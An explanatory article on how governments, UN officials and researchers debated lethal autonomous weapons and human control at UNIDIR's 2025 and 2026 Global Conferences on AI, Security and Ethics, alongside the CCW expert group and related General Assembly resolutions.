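# Autonomous weapons debates at the UNIDIR Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics

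## What are the UNIDIR conference and the UN talks on autonomous weapons?

The Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics is a public meeting on the uses of artificial intelligence in war and security. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), an autonomous UN institute that depends on voluntary funding, has held it twice in Geneva, on 27–28 March 2025 and on 18–19 June 2026. Diplomats, military officers, researchers, company staff and campaigners speak at the conference but do not negotiate there.

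The conference covers military AI as a whole, including logistics, intelligence, decision support and weapons. Governments discuss the narrower topic of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) elsewhere in the UN, mainly in an expert group that also meets in Geneva.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

LAWS can be described as weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention, though states have never agreed on a legal definition. At the 2025 conference, Jeroen van der Vlugt of the Dutch defence ministry gave the example of the Goalkeeper, a gun system on Dutch navy ships that can target incoming missiles and operates largely by itself. The Goalkeeper runs on an optimization algorithm and uses no AI, according to Afina and Mannsperger in *Benchmark I*, UNIDIR's account of what speakers said about governance that year.

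Whether the Goalkeeper is a LAWS depends on which definition is used. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) includes any weapon designed to select and engage targets without human intervention after activation, and the Goalkeeper seems to fit. But several governments told the UN Secretary-General in 2024 that certain anti-aircraft and missile defences should be excluded because they are defensive, follow deterministic rules and have served for decades without legal controversy. Governments also differed on whether a LAWS has to contain AI. UNIDIR describes LAWS as "a very specific subset of military AI", which roughly fits the newer systems but not the Goalkeeper.

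States also disagree over the words "lethal" and "identify". *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) reports that China, Israel, Russia and the United States want to keep "lethal" in the name, while most states want to drop it. Those states argue that lethality comes from how someone uses a weapon, and that the word could leave a loophole for weapons that only injure people or damage objects. India, Japan and Singapore would count a system only if it identifies, selects and engages its targets, because a looser test might include guided missiles. New Zealand, Panama, Switzerland and the United Kingdom answer that selecting a target already includes identifying it. Bruun and her co-authors think the underlying disagreement is about which weapons a future agreement would not cover. That seems right, because changing one verb would exempt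 whole classes of existing weapons.

### From a human rights report to an arms treaty

The UN discussion began as a human rights matter in April 2013, when Christof Heyns devoted his annual report to what he called lethal autonomous robotics. Heyns was the UN's Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, an independent expert reporting to the Human Rights Council. *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2013) used a definition that both the US Department of Defense and the campaigners at Human Rights Watch had already endorsed.

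Heyns classified weapons by how much control humans have over them. A drone has a human "in the loop", who decides whether to fire. A fully autonomous weapon leaves humans "out of the loop". Between these is the human "on the loop", who watches the machine and can override it. Heyns doubted that this kind of supervision would work, because a robot may decide in nanoseconds and its supervisor may have no practical access to the information behind the decision. In such cases, he argued, humans are effectively out of the loop.

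Governments capable of building such weapons were then saying that they had no plans to use them. Heyns replied that armies had first used aeroplanes and drones only for surveillance, and that good intentions tend to lapse once a technology offers an advantage over an enemy. He also reported the opposing argument that autonomous weapons might make war more humane and that rejecting them outright could lead to deaths. He recommended national moratoria on some activities and a high-level panel to work out an international policy. States discussed the report at the Human Rights Council on 30 May 2013. *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'*, an account by the campaign group Article 36, calls the session the first discussion of such weapons by states in an international forum.

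By 2014 the discussion had moved to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately. The CCW consists of a framework and five protocols, each on a particular type of weapon, so a new agreement on LAWS could become a sixth. It had 128 parties in May 2025, including all the major military powers. The CCW builds on international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, which requires fighters to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate harm, so police use of autonomous weapons and much of the human rights law that Heyns had started from became marginal to the discussion.

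The CCW's parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on LAWS in 2016, and it began work in 2017. It has agreed on some principles, including that IHL applies to these weapons and that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use them. In 2023 the parties gave it a mandate for 2024 to 2026 to formulate by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This wording is a compromise, because "elements" are building blocks for a later text rather than the text itself, and the "instrument" could be either a legally binding treaty or protocol or a political declaration. The group's deadline was the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in November 2026, but the parties asked it to finish before the end of 2025 if possible. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group and drafted the text it worked from, told governments in May 2025 that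 agreeing on a legally binding instrument would go beyond this mandate (in den Bosch, in *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*).

Consensus means that a decision passes only if no party objects. The experts needed consensus on the elements, and the parties needed it again to decide what to do with them, so a government that disliked the direction of the talks had several chances to stop them. It could also block specific items or wording. According to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), Russia first blocked the agenda at the November 2026 review conference and later refused the word "negotiate" in the final report, so the parties agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

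In den Bosch defended the consensus rule, arguing that a slow agreement that every state supports is better than a quick one that few of the militarily significant states support. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the countries that build them would restrain little at first. But consensus also lets the least willing government limit what all the others can agree to, which is why supporters of a treaty have looked to the General Assembly.

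### Resolution 78/241 and the 2024 report

The General Assembly includes every UN member and decides by vote. On 22 December 2023 it adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons, resolution 78/241 (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2023), by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. Austria proposed the text with 42 co-sponsors. Belarus, India, Mali and Russia voted against it, and the abstainers included China, Iran, Israel, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye. Human Rights Watch (2024) pointed out that five of the states that opposed it or abstained (China, India, Iran, Israel and Türkiye) were investing heavily in autonomous weapons.

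The Assembly affirmed that international law applies to these weapons, as CADE's *UN General Assembly adopts resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* notes, but it did not open treaty talks. It asked the Secretary-General to seek states' views on the humanitarian, legal, security, technological and ethical problems the weapons raise and on the role of humans in the use of force. It also asked him to invite views from international organizations, the ICRC, civil society, scientists and industry, and to report back the next year with all the replies attached.

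António Guterres released that report, A/79/88, on 6 August 2024. *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls* (Klare and Liang, 2024) says it covers the views of 73 states and 33 civil society organizations. The summary and Guterres's own conclusions take up the first 19 of 179 pages, and annexes containing the replies fill the rest. The summary attributes positions to "several States" or "many States" and rarely names them, so readers have to check the annexes to find out which government holds which view.

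The United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) summarizes a disagreement among governments over the main question, whether the world needs new law. Several governments wanted to negotiate a legally binding instrument to clarify how IHL applies and fill gaps in it. Others thought existing law was sufficient, or wanted a shared reading of it first. Many supported a "two-tier" approach, which would prohibit weapons that nobody could use lawfully and regulate the others. Regulation might limit the types of target, the area and duration of an attack, or the number of engagements.

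Many governments stressed the need for human control over the use of force. One dissenting view was that "meaningful human control", the standard most treaty supporters want the law to require, was not a useful focus and that no single standard would suit every case. Some said autonomous weapons could improve precision and reduce both the risk to soldiers and the mistakes caused by an operator's physical or mental state. Others feared that leaders would go to war more readily if fewer of their own troops were at risk, or that armed groups would get hold of the weapons.

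They also disagreed about the venue. Many considered the GGE the right place, and several warned that parallel talks would fragment the work. Others saw advantages in more inclusive forums, and one view was that the Assembly could consider starting treaty negotiations.

The second annex contains replies from the ICRC and from civil society groups, including Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Future of Life Institute and Stop Killer Robots, the coalition that campaigns for a treaty. It has no heading for industry, although the Assembly had asked for its views. Companies have been far more visible at the UNIDIR conference.

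In his own conclusions, Guterres called machines with the power and discretion to take human lives "politically unacceptable and morally repugnant". He repeated an earlier call for a legally binding instrument by 2026. It would prohibit LAWS that function without human control or oversight and that cannot comply with IHL, and would regulate all other autonomous weapons. The deadline was not binding, though it matched the end of the GGE's mandate, which did not require a treaty. The Assembly followed up with resolution 79/62, which led to two days of consultations in New York in May 2025.

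### The separate discussion of military AI

Until late 2024, governments discussing military AI at the UN focused almost entirely on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues call "an important yet narrow field of application" in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. The wider discussion had started outside the UN, at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The Netherlands hosted the first in 2023 and South Korea the second in 2024. The two governments then took the subject to the General Assembly, which adopted resolution 79/239 on 24 December 2024.

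The Assembly again asked the Secretary-General to collect views and write a report, but this time on "areas other than lethal autonomous weapons systems". This wording keeps the new discussion separate from the GGE's, so that the two don't compete. The new discussion could still cover command and control, intelligence, decision support, logistics, training and cyber operations.

The report appeared in June 2025. Guterres had received 49 submissions, 31 of them from UN member states. A year earlier, 73 states had made submissions in the LAWS exercise. Bruun and colleagues think the difference suggests that governments have better-developed positions on autonomous weapons than on military AI, which is plausible after a decade of meetings on autonomous weapons. Guterres recommended a dedicated and inclusive process on military AI.

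In resolution 80/58, on 1 December 2025, the Assembly chose the more modest option of three days of informal exchanges in Geneva, open to all states and to the ICRC, academia, civil society and industry. The vote was 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against. China and India, which had both withheld support from resolution 78/241, neither voted against this one nor abstained, so states' positions on military AI don't always match their positions on LAWS.

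The exchanges took place on 15–17 June 2026. Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) described them as a possible route to a permanent forum, but cautioned that the great powers are reluctant to make rules together.

The separation is less clear in practice than in the resolutions. Governments included autonomy in the use of force among their priorities for future talks on military AI. A commander who accepts an AI system's choice of target within a few seconds raises much the same worry as Heyns's supervisor on the loop, even though a human formally gives the order.

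### The conference

The conference grew out of the Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics (RAISE), which UNIDIR runs with Microsoft. At the first roundtable, held in Bellagio, Italy, in March 2024, participants settled on six priorities that became the themes of the 2025 conference: knowledge and capacity-building, trust-building, the human element, data practices, life cycle management, and addressing destabilization. UNIDIR uses "human element" to cover human control, judgment, oversight or intent in the use of military AI.

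UNIDIR counted nearly 500 participants and more than 50 expert speakers in 2025. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, read a message from the Secretary-General at the opening. Short "lightning talks" alternated with panels and with "deep dives" of about half an hour, and researchers showed posters outside the room. Much of the programme comes from an open call for proposals, which helps explain its variety.

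The UNIDIR programme behind the conference receives money from France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, South Korea, Switzerland and Microsoft. Advai, a company that tests AI systems for defence users, also supported the 2025 edition. That year, Microsoft and Advai each had a speaker on the panel of technology leaders, and the ambassadors of France, Italy, the Netherlands and South Korea sat on the trust-building panel with those of China and Pakistan. Michael Karimian of Microsoft, acting in a personal capacity, was also one of five jurors who reviewed proposals for talks. The funding matters because companies and these governments supplied many of the speakers, though none of this shows that funders influenced what was said.

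UNIDIR grouped the 2026 sessions under four themes: "Technology 101", applications and integration, stakeholder perspectives, and reflections for the present and the future. UNIDIR says that this edition "reached over 320,000 people worldwide", but that figure measures reach and isn't comparable with the previous year's 500 participants.

Neither programme has a session devoted to LAWS. *Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics 2025* comes closest, with a talk by the philosopher Jovana Davidovic on the purpose of human engagement in AI-enabled weapons and one by Troels Boe on autonomous drones in cities. *Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics 2026* has no session title containing the word "weapon". It includes talks on biased models, deepfakes of prisoners of war, investors, and the mental health of veterans.

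The timing also suggests that the conference is tied more closely to the UN talks on military AI than to those on autonomous weapons. The 2025 conference took place a few weeks before the deadline for submitting views under resolution 79/239, and UNIDIR presented the draft of that resolution as the background to the event. The 2026 conference opened the morning after the informal exchanges under resolution 80/58 closed, and UNIDIR described the two as consecutive. When UNIDIR introduced the 2026 programme, it cited resolutions 79/239 and 80/58 and the Secretary-General's report on military AI, but did not mention the CCW or resolution 78/241.

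Still, the conference has links to the UN talks. In den Bosch was chairing the GGE when he sat on the trust-building panel in 2025 as Dutch ambassador, and UNIDIR (2026) says its wider work on AI and autonomy informs both sets of talks.

UNIDIR has put the conference programmes and full recordings online. *AI's 'Oppenheimer moment'* (2025), from UN News, covered the first edition and emphasised calls to slow the AI race and bring technology companies into policymaking. UNIDIR published its three reports on the 2025 conference only in the run-up to the next one: *Benchmark I* on governance, a second report on technology and a third on use cases.

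*Benchmark I* is the most useful of these for autonomous weapons, but it mostly paraphrases speakers and names them in footnotes, so the wording of an argument is often Afina and Mannsperger's. A passage that begins with what "China" thinks is based largely on one ambassador's panel remarks. As of early December 2026, UNIDIR's conference page has recordings and a photo album of the second edition, held in 2026, but lists no comparable report.

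## What have governments and UN officials said at the conference?

In a short message to the 2025 conference, Secretary-General António Guterres warned against leaving life-and-death situations to "chance, code, or corporate interest" (UNIDIR, 2025). He said that humans must always keep control over "decision-making functions", guided by international law, human rights and ethical principles. He also described recent wars as testing grounds for AI applications that defy IHL and harm civilians.

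Guterres's message directed governments to resolution 79/239, which deals with military AI outside autonomous weapons, and to the report he was preparing under it. It did not mention LAWS or a treaty, although the previous August he had repeated his call for a legally binding instrument by 2026. The message cited the Pact for the Future, which UN members adopted in September 2024, for its promise to assess the risks and opportunities of military AI. The pact also commits states to advance their discussions on LAWS, according to UNIDIR's *A landmark forum for AI governance in security and defence*, but Guterres left that commitment out.

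This is weak evidence that Guterres had softened his position, since the conference was about military AI as a whole. But it makes his demand for human control vaguer than in 2024, when he tied it to a prohibition on weapons that lack such control. "Decision-making functions" could include a headquarters' planning software as well as a drone's choice of target, and he did not specify who must hold control or when.

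Afina and Mannsperger report that Peggy Hicks, a director at the UN human rights office, raised Guterres's call for a treaty in the opening panel. According to UN News, she argued that legal judgments that depend on context are no easier to translate into software now than when Heyns wrote in 2013, and that humans must still make life-and-death decisions. For example, judging whether an attack is proportionate means weighing the expected harm to civilians against a military advantage that may change by the hour. Saying this has become no easier is a strong claim after twelve years of progress in AI, and neither account gives her evidence for it. But her demand for human decisions could stand without that claim if the objection is to machines taking lives at all.

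Two of her colleagues, Tim Engelhardt and Isabel Ebert, spoke about data and human rights. They listed the rights that military and security uses of AI can affect, including the rights to life, liberty, privacy and a remedy. States must respect these rights and protect people from abuses by third parties, which would include companies. Human rights law applies in peacetime as well as in war, so it could cover autonomous weapons used by police, which the CCW talks largely leave aside.

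Izumi Nakamitsu's main argument, as Afina and Mannsperger summarize it, was that technologically advanced countries should not develop the norms for military AI alone, and that only the UN can offer inclusive, transparent and equitable discussions. She wanted countries without advanced AI to take part, and pointed to existing models such as open-ended working groups, independent scientific panels and technical expert groups. Nur Sulyna Abdullah of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for digital technology, also asked for developing countries to be included.

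Nakamitsu was talking about military AI, but her reasoning also applies to where talks on LAWS are held. The General Assembly has more members than the CCW has parties, so moving the talks there would let more governments speak. But a working group open to every state could still choose to decide by consensus, so the move would not by itself remove the veto.

### China on trust and unacceptable weapons

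Shen Jian, China's disarmament ambassador, spoke on the trust-building panel on 28 March 2025. He argued that without trust, the major AI powers would each develop their systems in isolation, with no shared norms and little knowledge of each other's work. According to Afina and Mannsperger's summary, this would lead to "technological feudalism" and risks to civilization.

Shen blamed much of the mistrust on export controls, which Beijing sees as an attempt to contain China's development, and on reported pressure on other countries to restrict technology transfers. Governments often justify such controls by arguing that any transfer could strengthen the importer's armed forces. Shen believes these national security concerns will deepen the mistrust if they go unchallenged. When each ambassador had to name one action that would build trust, he proposed to "define a line of national security"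 for export controls, UN News reports.

He connected this to autonomous weapons through the GGE, arguing that if countries split into rival AI ecosystems, they would lose the shared technical and normative ground that the GGE and other forums depend on. This is plausible for any agreement that requires governments to exchange technical information. It explains less about the GGE's existing disputes, since freer trade in chips would not settle which weapons a treaty should cover.

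China bases its proposals on two slogans from President Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative. "AI for All" means spreading the benefits of AI, because gaps in development can become gaps in security. "AI for Good" means AI should not entrench one power's military superiority, and includes "tiered regulation" of military AI. Afina and Mannsperger link these principles to a paper that China gave the GGE in 2022, but do not make clear whether Shen cited it.

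In China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), the government proposed to prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate "acceptable" ones. It gave the unacceptable kind five basic characteristics:

- Lethality: the weapon carries a sufficient lethal payload.
- Autonomy: no human intervenes or exercises control at any point in the task.
- Impossibility of termination: nobody can stop the weapon once it has started.
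- Indiscriminate killing: the weapon kills and maims whatever the conditions, scenario or target.
- Evolution: the weapon learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what humans expected.

China suggested a legal instrument against weapons that have all five characteristics, modelled on the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers. Such a ban would be very narrow. It would not cover a weapon that can be switched off, however independently it selects targets, or one that does not learn after it is built. The fourth characteristic further limits the ban to weapons that cannot distinguish between targets, which IHL already forbids. China described its list as open-ended, but if a weapon must have every characteristic to be banned, adding a sixth would exempt more weapons.

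Some weapons also fit neither category, such as a drone that hunts for enemy soldiers, cannot be recalled and does not learn. It does not meet China's definition of unacceptable, because it is not indiscriminate and does not evolve, but China also requires acceptable weapons to stay under human control and to let people suspend them at any time. China asked for more specific criteria for autonomy and evolution, which could have narrowed this gap, but the paper does not settle how states should treat such a drone.

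"Tiered regulation" in China's paper applies to the acceptable weapons, and each country would choose its own measures according to its national situation. International work would consist mainly of exchanges about reducing risk and, perhaps, ethical norms. *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics*, published by the Lieber Institute at the US military academy at West Point, also treats the five characteristics as cumulative. It argues that the position lets Beijing voice strong humanitarian principles while keeping room for supervised autonomous technologies. The wording of China's paper supports that reading, but China was also offering a legal prohibition of some weapons, which is more than a declaration of principles.

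### Singapore, the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates

Pak Shun Ng of Singapore's defence ministry argued that some capacity-building programmes, which train and advise governments on new technology, cover only the risks, and that some drift towards calls to ban capabilities. He thought this left governments badly placed to make their own decisions. He wanted training to cover opportunities too, and to reach policymakers, commanders and diplomats in a form they could use.

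None of this rules out a treaty on LAWS, since a government could study the risks and opportunities and still want a ban. But Ng's complaint is relevant to how treaties win support, because governments with few experts may learn about autonomous weapons from people who already want to prohibit them. The complaint would apply equally to training that came only from arms manufacturers.

Afina and Mannsperger present these views as Singapore's. They attribute the views to a panel of the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, which the Dutch foreign ministry set up in 2023 and whose members serve in a personal capacity. However, UNIDIR listed Ng under his ministry, so the views were probably close to official policy.

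Singapore prefers to start with national principles, under which military AI should be responsible, reliable, robust and safe throughout its life cycle. Ng also welcomed a February 2025 statement in which Southeast Asian defence ministers agreed to exchange information and good practice on AI. In *Benchmark III*, a report on use cases, Afina and Mannsperger (2026) point out that the region's most and least advanced countries are more than 60 places apart in global AI rankings. They expect consistent implementation to take a long time.

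Ng was also concerned about inconsistent terminology. Xiao Qian, an academic at Tsinghua University in Beijing, gave an example from unofficial talks between Chinese and American experts, where the two sides understood "automatic" and "autonomous" differently. The distinction matters for LAWS because China asked the GGE in a 2022 paper to distinguish between automatic and autonomous weapons.

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador and GGE chair, focused on testing. He argued that trust between states grows slowly, through sustained dialogue and practical steps. He said governments could share their risk assessment methods and test AI systems in realistic conditions to find failures before deployment. According to UN News, he also suggested considering AI together with cyber, quantum and space technologies. Neither that report nor *Benchmark I* includes any comment from him on the GGE's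 work.

Testing could make an autonomous weapon more predictable, which would help its users comply with international humanitarian law. It could not settle the dispute over whether a machine should select human targets, because treaty supporters might still want to ban a weapon that passed every test. Testing may appeal to governments partly because they can agree on it without agreeing on a prohibition.

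His colleague Jeroen van der Vlugt said the Dutch defence ministry is introducing AI first in logistics and business operations, where data management is most mature, and leaving autonomous systems, intelligence analysis and military decision-making for later. He also warned that a ministry has less control over its systems when private companies own most of the critical infrastructure. Guterres's phrase about corporate interest suggests a similar worry, though about who makes decisions rather than who owns the infrastructure.

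Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, recommended developing technology jointly with foreign partners instead of buying it and adding safeguards afterwards. His three "red lines" were national sovereignty, institutional credibility and mutual trust with partners. These restrict whom the country works with and how, but do not prohibit any weapon. He also described armed groups adapting civilian technology to disrupt shipping in the Red Sea. Rules aimed only at states' arsenals would not cover that kind of threat.

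### Who should make the rules

South Korea hosted the second REAIM summit, and its ambassador, Song Si-jin, defended the summits as an incubator for ideas and "gradual norm development". He argued that governments cannot manage military AI alone, because companies and researchers make many of the decisions that determine how a system behaves. REAIM gives companies and researchers their own sessions, alongside a political track in which invited states adopt a document at the end of each summit.

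On the trust-building panel, Song also warned against relying too heavily on the arms control treaties for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. He said that diplomats can learn from them, but that AI raises new problems and familiar analogies may hide real differences.

Vadim Kozyulin, an academic at the Diplomatic Academy of Russia, criticized forums like REAIM because not every state takes part. He was speaking for himself, and Afina and Mannsperger do not present his remarks as Russian policy. He argued that states left out of a framework have both a motive and good grounds to contest it, and that they may reopen questions the UN had already settled. He said real inclusion means bringing in every state despite political differences, because excluded states may have the military and technological power to shape how these systems develop.

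Some governments share the underlying concern. Afina and Mannsperger note that states UNIDIR consulted in 2025 questioned whether a forum outside the UN could sustain such discussions in the long term. But Kozyulin's reasoning also favours powerful holdouts. If rules lack authority until every military power joins, any one of them can weaken the rules by staying away. A smaller group may at least work out rules that others can adopt later, which is roughly Song's case for REAIM.

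Pakistan's ambassador, Bilal Ahmad, argued that to be legitimate and effective, governance must include countries from different regions and at different levels of development, as well as the states with significant military and technological capacity. His position combines Nakamitsu's concern for countries without advanced AI with Kozyulin's insistence on including powerful states. In his reported remarks, Ahmad does not say what should happen when the two groups disagree.

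Camille Petit of France and Leonardo Bencini of Italy also sat on the trust-building panel. UN News says both countries answered the question about building trust but does not report their answers, and *Benchmark I* attributes no remarks to either ambassador.

### The closing panels of 2026

Governments had a larger role at the end of the 2026 conference, when UNIDIR scheduled two 48-minute panels on 19 June. The first, on a "multi-layered approach" to governing AI in defence and security, featured Denis Zhuikov of Russia, Claudio Leopoldino of Brazil and Mahmoud ElNasharty of Egypt. The second, on the roles of different stakeholders, featured Anne Lazar-Sury of France and Ambassadors Song and Shen, who had also spoken in 2025.

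The remarks by the six are on video, but UNIDIR has not published a written account of them. Its article about the 2026 conference describes the event's purpose and format but does not report any national statements. There is therefore no written basis for saying that any of the six supported, opposed or even discussed a treaty on LAWS.

Two documents from the same month concern a different forum and do not show what Shen or Zhuikov said on 19 June, since diplomats often adjust their emphasis to the audience and the question. Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026) reports that Shen called the military use of AI an irreversible trend at the separate UN exchanges on military AI on 15 June. In a written paper, the Russian Federation (2026) set out its position on how the UN should handle military AI.

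UN officials also spoke in 2026. Nakamitsu had a 20-minute conversation on the first morning, and Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, had a 40-minute one. Ulysse Richard of the UN disarmament office gave a five-minute talk on keeping humans in the loop when AI decision-support systems retain information and change priorities. Kenya, which had no official on the 2025 programme, sent its technology envoy, Philip Thigo, and a defence ministry officer.

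### Governments missing from the programme

Neither edition's published programme lists a US government official, although several speakers each time came from American companies and universities. The programmes also list no officials from India, Iran, Israel, Türkiye or Austria, which proposed resolution 78/241 and is a leading advocate of a treaty. Human Rights Watch named five countries as heavy investors in autonomous weapons, and of these only China had an official on stage.

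These gaps limit what readers can learn from the conference about governments' positions. In the written accounts of 2025, Hicks, a UN official, gives the clearest support for a treaty, and no government speaker argues directly for or against one. If Austria had been on a panel, someone would probably have made the case for a treaty to Shen or in den Bosch, and a US official could have answered the complaint about export controls. However, the speaker lists do not cover the audience, and diplomats from any of these countries may have attended or asked questions from the floor.

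## What did speakers say about human control and enforcement?

Researchers and company staff discussed human control at the 2025 conference in more detail than the diplomats did. UNIDIR gave most of the morning of 28 March to the human element, with a panel of four speakers and a 35-minute talk by the philosopher Jovana Davidovic. Speakers in other sessions discussed how to check whether an army was obeying a rule on human control.

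### Whether the law already requires human control

Many states consider human control necessary for complying with IHL. They usually argue that only a person can make the judgments about targets and civilian harm that IHL requires.

Yasmin Afina of UNIDIR presented the contrary argument on the panel. In an account she co-wrote with Mannsperger, she is reported as saying that current treaties and customary law contain "no specific and precise obligation" for a human element. The account probably states her point correctly, since she co-wrote it, but it gives little of her reasoning.

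The two views lead to the same result for many weapons. If only a person can weigh civilian harm against military advantage, then existing duties imply some human involvement even though no article mentions it. But that implied duty would last only as long as machines did this worse than people. If a weapon could tell civilians from soldiers more reliably than soldiers do, a lawyer relying on existing law would struggle to explain why a person must still approve each attack. Afina and Mannsperger also record an argument that humans can be a liability, since people commit the violations of IHL that courts now deal with.

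Afina's point is about the law as it is (*lex lata*), not the law as it should be (*lex ferenda*), so a government could accept it and still want a treaty. Accepting it might even make the government want a treaty more, because a treaty could supply the missing duty. In consultations for Afina's *Regional Perspectives on the Application of International Humanitarian Law* (2025), states disagreed about whether new rules were needed, much as they had in their replies to the Secretary-General.

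Klaudia Klonowska of the Asser Institute, a Dutch centre for international law, presented a manual her team is compiling on how existing law applies to AI in warfare, from a system's development to its retirement. The manual could narrow disagreements about interpretation, but it cannot create duties that states have not accepted.

On either reading, states and individuals remain responsible for deciding to buy, deploy and use a weapon. Afina and Mannsperger conclude that the useful question is what human involvement contributes to obeying the law.

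### Davidovic's three questions

Davidovic, who works at the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), said that the choice between competing phrases, such as "meaningful human control" and "context-appropriate human judgment and control", is partly political. "Judgment" may better describe what some operations need, but it is also easier for governments that fear limits on their forces to accept. She argued that, whichever phrase a rule uses, an army cannot meaningfully comply with it unless the rule specifies why it requires a human, what kind of involvement it requires and when.

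The purpose of human control might be safety, responsibility, human dignity or the stability of institutions. These purposes can lead to quite different rules, but people who call for human control rarely separate them. If the purpose is safety, people should be involved wherever tests show that they reduce mistakes, which might not be at the moment of firing. If the purpose is to have someone to hold responsible, it may be enough to name an officer in advance. If the purpose is dignity, a person usually has to make the decision to kill. Davidovic thought that mixing these purposes produces inconsistent rules that nobody can verify.

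She distinguished four types of involvement:

- Control: a person can intervene in the system or halt it.
- Judgment: a person applies knowledge of the context to a specific decision.
- Deliberation: people think a decision through, which may be valuable in itself or because it improves the decision.
- Intent: the system's results stay in line with what the commander or operator wanted when starting it.

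Her last question was about the stage of targeting. Targeting starts with forming the commander's intent, followed by developing and validating targets, analysing which capabilities to use, carrying out the mission and assessing the damage. AI tools can be used at any of these stages, so a planner, procurement officer or legal adviser cannot apply a requirement that specifies neither the stage nor the form of involvement.

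Davidovic's most controversial claim was that ethical principles do not necessarily rule out AI with lethal capabilities, provided that "appropriate human intention" is preserved. In her view, this need not mean that a human presses the final button. Her position has some merit. An officer who approves strikes every few seconds may, like Heyns's supervisor on the loop, understand very little about them. An officer who spends a day setting narrow limits on an attack's targets, area and duration might have more influence over the result, even though a machine picks the moment to fire.

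Many treaty supporters would not accept this, and neither, it seems, would Peggy Hicks of the UN human rights office, who insisted that humans must make life-and-death decisions. If a machine selects the victim, nobody has decided to kill that particular person, even if humans made a careful plan that morning. A defender of Davidovic could answer that gunners who shell a distant trench do not choose their victims individually either. But a LAWS selects one person over another, which a shell does not do, and the objection is to giving a machine that choice.

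Davidovic's questions can make the objection more precise, though they do not settle the dispute. Someone who holds it could say that the purpose of human control is dignity, the type is judgment and the stage is the execution of the mission. An army could follow that rule, but it would have to guess what Guterres meant by keeping control over "decision-making functions". Davidovic developed the framework later in 2025 in a comment for *Nature Machine Intelligence*, which PRIO (2025) describes as building directly on conversations at the conference.

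### Limits before deployment

On the same morning's panel, Paolo Benanti of the Pontifical Gregorian University drew on the political scientist Langdon Winner to argue that deploying a technology is never neutral, because it shifts power, redistributes risk and changes which choices remain available. Afina and Mannsperger infer that governments must discuss which forms of lethal autonomy are permissible before any are deployed. They add that limits are much harder to impose on a system once an army has built its doctrine and purchasing around it.

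This matters for Davidovic's framework because some types of involvement depend on the hardware. If a rule requires that a person can always halt a drone, engineers have to build in a communication link and a stop command. A commander can limit a mission's area and duration with an order, but only if the drone can follow those limits.

Benanti's advice comes too late for some weapons already in use. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) calls weapon systems with increasingly autonomous functions "a fact of contemporary conflicts". His advice still applies to weapons that armies have not yet fielded and to new uses of existing ones.

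Davidovic herself has since described a technology that current proposals do not fit. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) examines agents built on large language models, which can make plans, operate other software and remember earlier steps. An army might use one to combine reports from drones, satellites, patrols and intercepted messages. In her example, a commander says one of several trucks may hold a hostage and asks which one. The agent works out an answer from all the sensors, and can also decide which to trust and where to look next.

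Davidovic argues that by the time a person approves a strike, the agent has already made the choices that led to it. In a summary for BABL AI, an auditing firm where she is chief ethics officer, she compares the agent to a police officer who hides a suspect's alibi from a prosecutor. The prosecutor files the charges in good faith, but the officer determined the outcome.

She also considers the reply that human judgment enters earlier, when developers design and test the agent. She answers that neither the developers' intent nor the commander's can sufficiently explain a particular outcome, because the agent sets its own sub-goals and draws on its memory as events unfold. This is a problem for her 2025 position, which relied on human intent in cases where no person directly triggers the weapon.

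Davidovic's comparison is weakened by the fact that commanders have always depended on staff who choose what to show them, so selection alone can't be the objection to AI agents. Staff officers differ from such agents in that a commander can question them and a court can punish them. Davidovic thinks a ban on such agents in data fusion and battle management would be unrealistic. She recommends new testing methods, technical safeguards that do not rely on a language model, and no longer treating a human signature as a safety measure.

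She presented this work at the 2026 REAIM summit and was not on UNIDIR's programme that year. Ulysse Richard gave a short talk on a similar subject at UNIDIR's 2026 conference, but UNIDIR has published only a recording of it.

### A naval gun and a drone that hunts people

The answers to Davidovic's questions differ greatly between weapons such as the Dutch navy's Goalkeeper anti-missile gun and an imaginary drone that an army sends over a town for two hours to find and kill enemy soldiers. This comparison is only an illustration and does not come from Davidovic's reported remarks.

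For the Goalkeeper, human involvement is mainly for safety, such as making sure the gun does not fire at a friendly aircraft. Dignity is barely a concern when the target is a missile, and responsibility can rest with the officer who orders the crew to switch the gun on. There may be no time for anyone to approve each shot at an incoming missile, so the useful types of involvement are intent, when the crew decides to activate the gun, and control, if the crew can stop it. People make most of their decisions before the engagement. A rule that required approval for every shot could get the crew killed without protecting any civilians.

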